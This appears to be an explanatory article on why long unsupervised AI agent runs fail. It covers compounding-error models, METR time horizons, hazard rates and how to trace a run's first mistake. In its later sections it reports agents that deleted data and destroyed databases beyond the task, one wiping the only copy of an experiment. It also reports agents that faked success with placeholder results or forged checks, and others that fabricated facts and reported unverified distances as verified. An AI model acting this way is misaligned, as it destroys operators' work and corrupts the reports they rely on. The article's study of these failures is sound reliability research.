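# Context pollution, cascading errors and confident wrong outputs in unsupervised AI agents

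## Estimating how often a long run will fail

At each step, an AI agent's language model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result. A run is the whole sequence of steps on one task. Anyone who wants to leave an agent alone for several hundred steps should first estimate how likely the run is to come out right. The quickest estimate needs only one number, p, the probability that a single step is right. If p is the same at every step, the steps are independent, and nobody repairs a wrong step, then the probability that all n steps of a run are right is p^n.

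If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. The run length that an agent completes with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance, that gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows runs about ten times as long. If the operator wants a 99% chance instead, the agent with p = 0.999 can run for only 10 steps. A 90% chance over 500 steps requires p = 0.9^(1/500), or about one mistake in 4,700 steps.

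### Do errors have to compound?

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same arithmetic to language models in general. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun assumed that each token has some probability e of making the answer wrong, and that later tokens cannot correct the error. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. He concluded that long answers are bound to go wrong and that only a major redesign could fix this.

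The algebra is right. But it needs errors to be independent, and it needs them to be permanent, and neither is safe to assume.

Errors may not be permanent. If the agent catches and fixes a share r of them before they do damage, the effective error rate is e(1 − r). With 1% errors over 100 steps, fixing 30% of them raises the chance of success from 37% to about 50%, and fixing 70% raises it to about 74%. The agent can run about 1/(1 − r) times as long for the same chance of success, so fixing 70% of errors extends the run length with a 50% chance of success from 69 steps to 231. With repair, the chance of success still falls exponentially toward zero as runs get longer, as LeCun argues, but more slowly than he suggests.

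If the agent can fix an old mistake at any later step, its chance of being in a good state levels off instead of falling toward zero as the run gets longer. Suppose an agent in a good state slips with probability 0.01 per step, and an agent in a bad state recovers with probability 0.1 per step. The chance of being in a good state then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. This is an optimistic extreme, because it requires every mistake to be both visible and reversible. An agent that edits code until the tests pass may be fairly close to it, but one that has already sent a customer the wrong invoice is not. Researchers have measured how often agents actually recover, and those measurements belong with the work on finding where a run first went wrong.

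The pessimistic reading has not held up, at least at the level of tokens. In one experiment in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a small open model wrote about 3,500 tokens to work through a 24-step calculation and got it right in most runs. To succeed more than half the time at that length, a model has to make fewer than one fatal error per 5,000 tokens. Either errors are very rare or most of them aren't fatal, and the second seems likelier because reasoning models spend much of their text checking their work.

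The independence assumption is harder to assess because it can make the estimate either too pessimistic or too optimistic. It is too pessimistic if errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks cause no errors and the other half cause errors at 2% of steps. The average error rate is still 1%, but success over 100 steps is now 57% instead of 37%, because more of the errors occur in runs that would have failed anyway. The estimate can be too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely. Models tend to make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones (self-conditioning), and an older result addresses how severe this kind of effect can get.

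*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies a learner that copies an expert and errs with probability at most ε in the situations the expert encounters. One error can put the learner in a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no training, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. A first error at step t of a T-step run can therefore lead to T − t + 1 wrong steps. Summing over every step where the first error could occur gives a total that grows with εT², compared with εT if errors were independent. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, independent errors produce 0.1 wrong steps on average, while the εT² bound allows 10. At 200 steps, the figures are 0.2 and 40.

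This is an upper limit on the number of wrong steps, not a forecast, and it doesn't directly estimate the chance that the final result is right. The quadratic growth applies to a learner trained only on situations the expert encountered. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed that training the learner on the situations it gets itself into can reduce the growth to linear. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own runs probably has some of the same effect, which is a reason to think that today's agents stay well below the limit, but not that their errors no longer compound.

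### Half-lives and falling hazards

These calculations all depend on p, and nobody has a good way to measure p for real work. People have instead measured how success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It has agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the agents' success against human time. The 50% time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the human working time at which that curve passes through 50%. Agents are usually much faster than people, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for ten hours.

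The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the compounding model fits METR's first data pretty well if human minutes replace steps. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far, then stays constant through a task. The chance of success decays exponentially with task length, so doubling the length squares the chance of success, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The formula from the start of this section still applies, so the horizon for success probability p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon for probability q. An 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% one, and a 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, METR had found an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord thought close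 enough given the noise.

Ord also tentatively suggested a cause. If the fit was good, tasks were probably long chains of subtasks in which failing any one meant failing the whole task, and the agents of the time were not very good at recovering. People seemed to do better. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half. A constant hazard would reduce it to about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%.

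In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k). The parameter λ sets the overall scale, and k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), rises (k > 1) or falls (k < 1) as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every model and near 0.6 for most, while for humans it was about 0.37. Over years of progress, λ had changed a lot but k had hardly changed. This persuaded Ord to drop his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February. He noted that an extra parameter always improves a fit, but that this doesn't explain why k was significantly below 1 for every model.

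The choice of curve matters a great deal to an operator, especially when the stakes are highest. The table gives the longest task that an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could take on at higher required success rates. The log-logistic curve is the kind METR fits, with its slope set here so that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Chance of success wanted | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 1 |
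|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 2 h 30 min |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 1 h 7 min |
| 99% | 9 min | 30 s | 6 min |

If an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours, its 99% horizon is about nine minutes under constant hazard and about thirty seconds under the Weibull. Beyond the 50% point the order flips, and a 20-hour task has a 25% chance of success under constant hazard and about 35% under the Weibull. Hamilton found that the log-logistic fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but his Weibull fits give a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord leans slightly toward the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he puts more emphasis on 99% horizons being "deeply uncertain". That seems right, because almost all of the information in a curve like this is around the middle, and the 99% point is far out in the tail.

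### Why the curve alone can't show what happens inside a run

Hamilton's result may not be a fact about agents, because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard, as Ord had already noted in a 2025 footnote. In the earlier mixture, where half the tasks cause no errors and the other half cause errors at 2% of steps, 57% of runs survive the first 100 steps, and 90% of those survive the next 100. The survival rate rises, though the agent hasn't changed, because the runs that remain are mostly on easy tasks.

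Real work is at least this mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research staff's tasks. In those figures, agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the software that serves a trained model). Averaging over kinds of work with such different success rates will change the shape of any success curve.

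In November 2026, Zhao proved the footnote's point. A mixture of constant-hazard tasks can produce exactly any log-logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less. More generally, if tasks differ in difficulty by some unknown multiplier on the hazard, a fitted Weibull shape is only a lower limit on the shape within a task. A fit of 0.6 is compatible with a true shape of 0.6, 1 or 2, and at 2 the risk climbs steeply as the task goes on. More data of the same kind would not help, because METR's data never contain the same task at two lengths. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty between tasks, and the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's typical figure for agents.

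Predicting the result of one new task from the same mix requires only the overall curve, but deciding what to do partway through a run depends on whether the risk really rises or falls as the run goes on. If it falls, an agent that has run for five hours without failing has a good chance of succeeding and should carry on. If it rises, it is better to split the work into shorter pieces.

Repeating runs recovers some of the missing information. Two runs of the same task will tend to agree, both right or both wrong, if tasks differ a lot in difficulty, but will agree no more than chance if tasks are all alike. In METR's data, all runs of a given task by a given model agree 83% of the time, against about 60% if the runs were independent of the task's difficulty, a figure that Zhao takes from other work on the same data. In Zhao's model, the length at which r runs all succeed with a given probability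 is the single-run length divided by r^(1/k), where k is now the shape parameter within a task. With a constant hazard (k = 1), four runs would all succeed half the time only at a quarter of the single-run horizon. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría measured the factor for four runs at 2.3 to 2.4, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6. So the same data that gave a falling hazard now give, if anything, a rising one within a task.

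The evidence that the hazard rises is limited. In Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs, none of the main specifications gave an interval that clearly indicated a falling hazard. In METR's older release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five frontier models. In the newer release, only five frontier models had enough runs from separate batches for the stricter version of the test, and three of them showed a rising hazard. But when Zhao kept only the tasks where METR had actually timed people, none of ten models showed one.

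Interpreting k as a description of what happens within a run also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and proves that end-of-task results alone usually can't reveal when it is false. Zhao therefore tested it directly on a task where a script can check every step. The model got a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplied the current value by the next entry in one list and added the next entry in the other. A 24-step task was exactly the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, and Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, did 100 such tasks eight times at each length.

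When the task stopped at 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got all 24 right. When it continued to 48, 573 of 800 (72%) got the same first 24 right. In three more experiments on fresh tasks, the share of runs with every shared step right also fell when the task was longer. It fell by 9.5 to 14 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, and by 31.5 points on a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which did 48 steps alone and then as the first half of 96. In one of the Qwen experiments, the model failed 1.8% of the time on steps 19 to 24 when those were the last steps, and 13.4% of the time when the task continued.

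Asking for more steps also means longer lists in the prompt, so Zhao separated the two effects by supplying the long lists while asking for only the first 24 values. On Qwen3-8B, most of the damage came from the lists, which added only 144 tokens of input, and the effect of the larger request was indistinguishable from zero in that experiment. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half the damage, and the larger request clearly hurt too. The risk per step also rose within the long runs. If it never grew on average within each task, the chance of surviving 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of surviving 24, but on Qwen3-8B it was at least 50 percentage points lower than that square.

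These are small models on a toy task with no tools, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a coding agent. But a step that an agent gets right in a short test can be harder inside a long job, so multiplying up the results of short runs can underestimate how often a long run will fail. Zhao also found that starting a new task at step 25 from the correct intermediate value brought the error rate back to the short-task level. The main difficulty in using checkpoints this way is that somebody has to know the value is correct.

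### What METR's horizons can and can't support

Horizons have grown quickly, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Stronger models have followed since that March post, so 12 hours is no longer the record. The 12-hour estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the central number literally, because the test set has few very long tasks, agents now solve nearly all of the set, and many of the human times on the long tasks are guesses. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

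METR's update of 20 November 2026 tries to get past this ceiling by adding more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff gave poor ratings to the evaluations that models designed. This is a reason to be wary of using a time horizon from coding tasks to predict how a run will go on work such as literature review, which has no test suite to reveal errors.

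In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for error in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend is therefore fairly reliable, but an operator with a job to run next week needs the current length of the horizon, which is less certain.

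Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Several of the stricter entries in the table above fall within that flat range. If a 25-minute task is barely harder for an agent than a 3-minute one, there may be no meaningful point between them where the agent's reliability crosses 99%.

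There is also now some evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how coding agents perform on its researchers' own work. Its main result, as reported by Udinmwen, is that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That puts the 50% point at around two or three hours, so under constant hazard the 80% horizon would be 40 minutes to an hour. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Naam compares the companies' data with forecasts. His ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, which he compares with 26.7 hours from an extrapolation of METR's chart.

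The 26.7-hour figure deserves some suspicion because it was converted from scores on a general capability index and METR never measured it. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, and a short impossible task sharply lowers an 80% horizon. But the gap between 12 minutes and most of an hour doesn't depend on METR. The two OpenAI figures may not cover quite the same tasks or months. If they are even roughly comparable, applying the half-life formula to OpenAI's 50% figure would have overestimated the 80% horizon by a factor of three to five.

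### A procedure

The best estimate comes from running the agent on work like the work it is going to do.

1. Collect tasks that match the planned run in kind, in length and in how much material the agent has to read at the start. Zhao's lists are the reason for the last of these.

2. Run every task the same number of times, at least four, with the same model and the same harness (the software that feeds the model its input and runs its tools). Spread the runs over different days, because runs that share a server on a bad afternoon can fail together. Count timeouts and unreadable answers as failures. Don't throw out the tasks that always succeed or never do, however uninformative they look: in Zhao's simulations this kind of filtering biased the estimates.

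3. Report how often all the repeats of a task succeed, next to the average. Suppose the average is 80%. If every task has an 80% chance, four repeats all succeed only 41% of the time and any given run is a gamble. If four-fifths of tasks always work and the rest never do, the figure is 80%, and the sensible move is to find out which tasks are hopeless and keep them away from the agent. More attempts, or a vote among them, can't rescue a task that the agent never gets right.

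4. Pick a checkpoint in advance and record whether each run is still correct when it gets there. For a few tasks, make a short version that is identical to the opening of the long one and run both. If the agent does worse on the shared part of the long version, then short tests are flattering it.

5. Quote success rates only at lengths and standards that the tests actually reached, and don't extrapolate from a 50% horizon to a 99% one. The compounding formula gives the price of doing it properly. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 299 runs without a single failure, over tasks drawn fresh from the real workload. Twenty clean runs in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%.

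## Finding where a run first went wrong

An operator can use a success rate to estimate how likely the next run is to succeed, but not to learn why the last one failed. The step where an error becomes visible is usually a poor guide to where it began. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose changes the program git tracks. At step 23, the agent tried to record the finished pages in git and got an error because it was not in a repository. The run had gone wrong at step 2, when the agent tried to move into the repository. That command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote the whole site in the wrong place.

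### Tracing a failed run

A broken dependency, an outdated test file or a test that passes only sometimes can make an agent's correct work look wrong, so it should be checked that the agent failed before it is blamed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends rerunning the same work with one thing changed (the agent, the harness or the environment) to see whether the failure happens again.

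The next task is to rebuild the run as a numbered list of steps, with the agent's stated reasoning, its action and the result for each. The list should come from the raw logs, because the agent's closing summary may repeat the mistake. It should also mark any points where the harness cut or summarized the history, since the agent could only act on what was still in its context (everything the model is shown when it chooses its next step).

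Next, the reviewer reads forward from step 1 and judges each step on what the agent knew at that point. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as an error if it is a decision that changes something (reading a file doesn't count), was wrong on the evidence the agent had, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The earliest such step is the first mistake, though a later step may still make up for it.

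This can be hard to apply, even to the git run. Zhao and colleagues put the decisive error at step 2, but they could see the whole run when they judged it. A successful change of folder also prints nothing, so at step 2 the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. A strict reader of the three conditions could instead put the first mistake at step 6, where the agent committed itself to the folder without checking where it was. Either way, the fix is to print the current folder before building anything in it.

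After marking the first mistake, a reviewer can sort the later wrong steps into root errors, which are fresh mistakes, and cascade errors, which are consequences of earlier ones. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the step would have been right if the agent's belief at the time had been true. Writing the web pages would have been fine inside the repository, so those steps are cascade errors, and correcting any one of them alone would achieve nothing.

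The last step is to search the rest of the run after the first mistake for anything that contradicted the agent's belief, and to record whether the agent acted on it, mentioned it and carried on, or never mentioned it. If no such evidence appeared, the agent needs an extra check that would produce it. If the evidence appeared and the agent ignored it, more output of the same kind probably won't help.

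Sometimes two explanations fit the log equally well. In that case the right entry is "unresolved", as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also advises.

### What 2,518 labelled runs show

Rahman and colleagues applied their rule to 2,518 runs from three benchmarks: 1,851 runs of computer use in a terminal, 565 of software engineering (mostly fixing reported problems in real code) and 102 of bioinformatics data analysis. The agents used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. The terminal and software engineering runs averaged around 30 steps and the bioinformatics runs around 10. The longest run had 200.

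Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. For software engineering and computer use, the researchers also checked the labels for all the other steps against existing datasets. They released 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

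Sorting all the runs by outcome, and by whether they contain a first mistake, gives roughly these numbers:

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake marked | 343 | 780 |
| No first mistake marked | 810 | 588 |

Agents recovered and solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake. The 588 failures in the bottom row are 43% of all failed runs. No single step in them met the three conditions, and they seem to have gone wrong gradually, through several weak decisions. The annotators may have missed a mistake in some of them, but probably not in most. So in perhaps two out of five failed runs, an operator would be wrong to blame a single step.

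In 38.5% of runs, a judge model (a language model that assesses another model's work) found no sign in the agent's later reasoning that it had noticed its first mistake. In 72.6%, the agent kept acting without correcting the mistake. When agents did notice, it was usually because the environment had printed an error message. They caught the mistake without a visible failure in only about one run in seven.

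Software engineering agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test exposes a bug whether or not the agent suspects one, and a passing test confirms the fix, while many terminal tasks offer nothing comparable. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers call the contrast directional because it rests on smaller samples.

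Noticing a mistake seems to do very little by itself to help agents recover. Within each of these two domains, recovery rates for agents that noticed their mistake and agents that didn't differed by at most two percentage points. Pooling the domains makes noticing appear harmful, because most of it happens in computer use, where few runs recover anyway.

The most conspicuous errors in a log often result from earlier ones, so the search for the first error often has to go further back. Judge models classified 6,967 errors by type and as either root or cascade errors. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all errors but only 24% of first errors, and just over a third of them were root errors. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all errors and 46% of first errors. The share of root errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in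 the last. These splits are rough, since two judge models agreed on root versus cascade with a kappa of only 0.64.

In 84.1% of the failed software engineering and computer-use runs, the last step is labeled "correct", which helps explain why such failures escape notice. The figure is partly due to the definition, because a failed run with no wrong step automatically ends on a correct one, and such runs are 43% of the failures. If the 84.1% includes these runs, as the definition implies, the share among failed runs with a marked first mistake is closer to 70%. That is still a large majority, so looking at only the last few steps is a bad way to check a run.

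Solved runs can be worth tracing too. Rahman and colleagues audited all the runs for unsafe actions and found 65, including 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. None of these actions was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible destructive action, depending on which model judged them.

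A search for the first mistake can miss this kind of damage, because 54% of the unsafe actions were at steps that the annotators had labelled correct. The audit also found agents that faked success with placeholder results or forged checks, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test. An operator who cares about side effects has to check for them separately, including in runs that pass.

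### Errors come in bursts

The step labels also show that errors are more likely after other errors. In software engineering, 3.0% of correct steps were followed by a wrong one, compared with 40.4% of wrong steps. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. One can use these rates to model a run as a chain with two states, correct and wrong, where the next state depends only on the current one.

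Let a be the chance that a wrong step follows a correct one, and b the chance that a wrong step follows a wrong one. Over a long run, switches from correct to wrong steps must be as frequent as switches back. If a share w of steps is wrong, then (1 − w)a = w(1 − b), so w = a/(a + 1 − b). For software engineering, w is 0.030/(0.030 + 0.596), or 4.8%. A burst of wrong steps has probability 1 − b of ending after each step, so it lasts 1/(1 − b) steps on average, or about 1.7. Correct stretches last 1/a steps on average, or about 33.

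For computer use, the same formulas give 11.2% wrong steps, in bursts averaging 2.4 steps and separated by about 19 correct steps. The chain's estimates are fairly close to the rates from counting the labels directly, which are 4.3% in software engineering (737 of 17,117 steps) and 10.9% in computer use (6,257 of 57,622). If errors were independent at a rate of 4.8%, bursts would average only 1.05 steps.

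But an agent can return to correct steps without recovering from its mistake. In the git run, an annotator could label a neatly written web page a correct step even though it is in the wrong folder. The labels describe the agent's decisions, but the task's outcome depends on the state of the files. This is why bursts can be so short even though only 30.5% of runs with a first mistake end in success.

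The pooled figures can't prove that one error causes another, even though a step is about 13 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Suppose that in 12% of runs the task is beyond the agent, and each step is wrong with probability 40.4% whatever came before it. In the other 88% of runs, the agent never errs. Every wrong step then comes from a run in the first group, so the step after it is also wrong 40.4% of the time. Across all runs, the step after a correct one is wrong 3.0% of the time. These rates match the software engineering figures, although no error in this example influences any other.

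Real runs aren't split that neatly, since 46% of the software engineering runs contain at least one wrong step. But they do differ from each other more than a single chain predicts. With the computer-use figures, the chain predicts that a run of average length (31 steps) would have no wrong step about 18% of the time, but 55% of the computer-use runs have none. Variation in run length explains some of this gap, because short runs are more often clean, but probably not all of it. So some of the clustering probably comes from errors being concentrated in particular runs, as one would expect if some tasks are harder than others.

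*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in tools that try to predict, partway through a run, whether it will fail. Researchers usually score these tools by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5. In one example, an agent attempted two bug-fixing tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's known failure rate, using no information from the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 among runs of the same task.

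Across whole benchmarks, such a predictor scored as high as 0.945, but it scored only 0.50 within each task. Actual early-warning monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within a task. Current monitors are therefore nearly useless early in a run for identifying which of several attempts at the same task is going wrong, though the signal improves later.

Comparing repeated runs of the same task controls for differences in task difficulty. Planting an error and keeping everything else the same, as in the experiments in the next section, is an even better way to show that the error causes later ones.

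### Early origins and unused evidence

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Villanova University, traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a collection of failures on question-answering tasks that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. For each run, the Villanova researchers wanted to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure and trace what happened to it along the way. An instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. These records have no human agreement figure, which is a real weakness, but each one points to specific steps that a reader can check.

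The fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of runs the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26% it was a fact, lookup result or check that an agent had fabricated.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68 (88%) the agents did nothing about it. Of those 60 runs, there were 41 in which the agents never mentioned the evidence and 19 in which they acknowledged it but went on as before. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

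These were all failed runs, so the 72% can't show by itself that ignoring evidence makes runs fail. Agents may ignore many warnings in successful runs too. Zhao and colleagues compared 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks. Visible error signals were about equally common in the failed runs (72%) and the successful ones (74%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, while in the failed runs they did so before the run became unrecoverable only 37% of the time. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may produce clearer signals, but it fits the Villanova result.

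Agents reacted to a problem in 34 of the 95 Villanova runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these reactions fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, which a restored agent would have followed again. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to state that the agents shared. The researchers based these counts on the logs and did not restore any agents and rerun them. The tasks were also sandboxed, so almost nothing outside the run could change, and the counts can't show how often a restore would fail because an email had already been sent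 or a payment made.

Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive error came at a median of step 7 in failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps. Half of the runs had become unrecoverable by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. Within a run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, so there was usually less time to intervene than the other medians suggest.

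Other data are less lopsided. In the failed computer-use runs in TRAVERSE, the median first mistake came at step 7, and the median run had 24 steps. In the failed software engineering runs, the medians were step 14 and 23 steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) covers 486 failed customer-service and coding runs that three people annotated by hand. The critical errors in those runs often came in the middle or late in the run.

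Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. A failure may originate in a false assumption in the plan at step 3 but only become hard to avoid after an action at step 20. Nobody has applied all of these definitions to the same set of runs, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement they explain. The safest course for an operator is to read from the beginning and continue past the first fifth of the run.

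### What labels can't establish

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark covering web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened each kind of task by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks into one. They collected over 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. As tasks grew longer, success rates held up reasonably well at first and then dropped sharply, at a different length in each domain.

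A judge model assigned the failures to seven categories. Planning errors and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer. In TRAVERSE, memory and context problems made up only 1.2% of mistakes, but the two studies may be labelling similar behaviour differently. HORIZON's forgetting category includes cases where the agent disregards an instruction that is still in the context, while Rahman and colleagues put ignored constraints under planning. Anyone deciding between a better memory system and a better planner should therefore look at the runs behind the labels.

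In HORIZON, two experts who labelled 40 failed runs agreed with a kappa of 0.61. The judge model agreed with one human annotator at 0.84, also on 40 runs. The higher figure doesn't establish that the judge's labels are reliable, because a judge that closely matches one person's labels also repeats that person's mistakes.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) raises a more basic objection to most of the work in this section. From a finished log, a reader can see that an earlier error and a failure occurred in the same run, but can't tell whether the run would have succeeded without the error. HORIZON has a category for failures that build on earlier mistakes, but nobody resumed those runs with the mistakes removed.

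To test such a claim, the operator can restore the run to a saved point, change only the suspect part of the history, let the same agent continue, and compare the result with continuations from the unchanged history. Both versions need several attempts because the agent won't act identically each time. Editing the history isn't enough if the error also changed something outside it. Deleting the failed command from the git agent's history leaves the web pages in the wrong folder, so the agent would face a situation that could never have arisen. The operator has to go back to a point before the error or repair the files as well.

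It can also be hard to restore a run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. At a low failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and at a higher rate, 20 did. The runs differed because the snapshots left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position fixed the problem. Comparing restored copies of the same state would not have revealed the error, because the copies always agreed with each other.

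All this is too much work for most failed runs. It makes more sense when a failure keeps coming back or the proposed fix is expensive.

### Can a model do the tracing?

Reading hundreds of steps by hand is slow, so a model that could do it would be useful. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 184 failed runs in Who&When. They defined the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and only 14.2% for naming the decisive step.

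Later methods have done better. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0% of the runs by automatically assembled teams and 29.1% of the longer runs by a hand-built team. Part of the improvement presumably comes from newer underlying models.

It isn't entirely clear what a high score on Who&When means, however. When the Villanova researchers compared their results with the human labels in 88 of the runs, both marked the same step as the origin in 40. In 37, the researchers marked an earlier step, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. The Villanova study also found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 hand-built runs. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human labellers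 blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25. A tracing tool that matches these labels perfectly will therefore sometimes attribute a software crash to a web-browsing agent, so it makes sense to rule out the harness first.

*Who&When Pro* avoids human judgment by creating failures whose causes are known. It replayed the start of successful runs exactly and then injected a single error into each replay, producing 12,326 failed runs in total. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept an injected error only if the error changed the outcome from success to failure.

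A good score on injected errors may not carry over to an operator's failed runs, though, because those contain only natural errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found surface cues in *Who&When Pro* that can help identify the injected step. On another benchmark, which mixes injected errors with agents' own, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but did better on the injected errors and worse on the natural ones.

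TRAVERSE is closer to that situation. Rahman and colleagues gave six large models the failed runs and asked them to find the first mistake in each. The table shows how often each model identified the right step or came within three steps of it.

| Judge model | Software engineering, exact | Software engineering, within 3 | Computer use, exact | Computer use, within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
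| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
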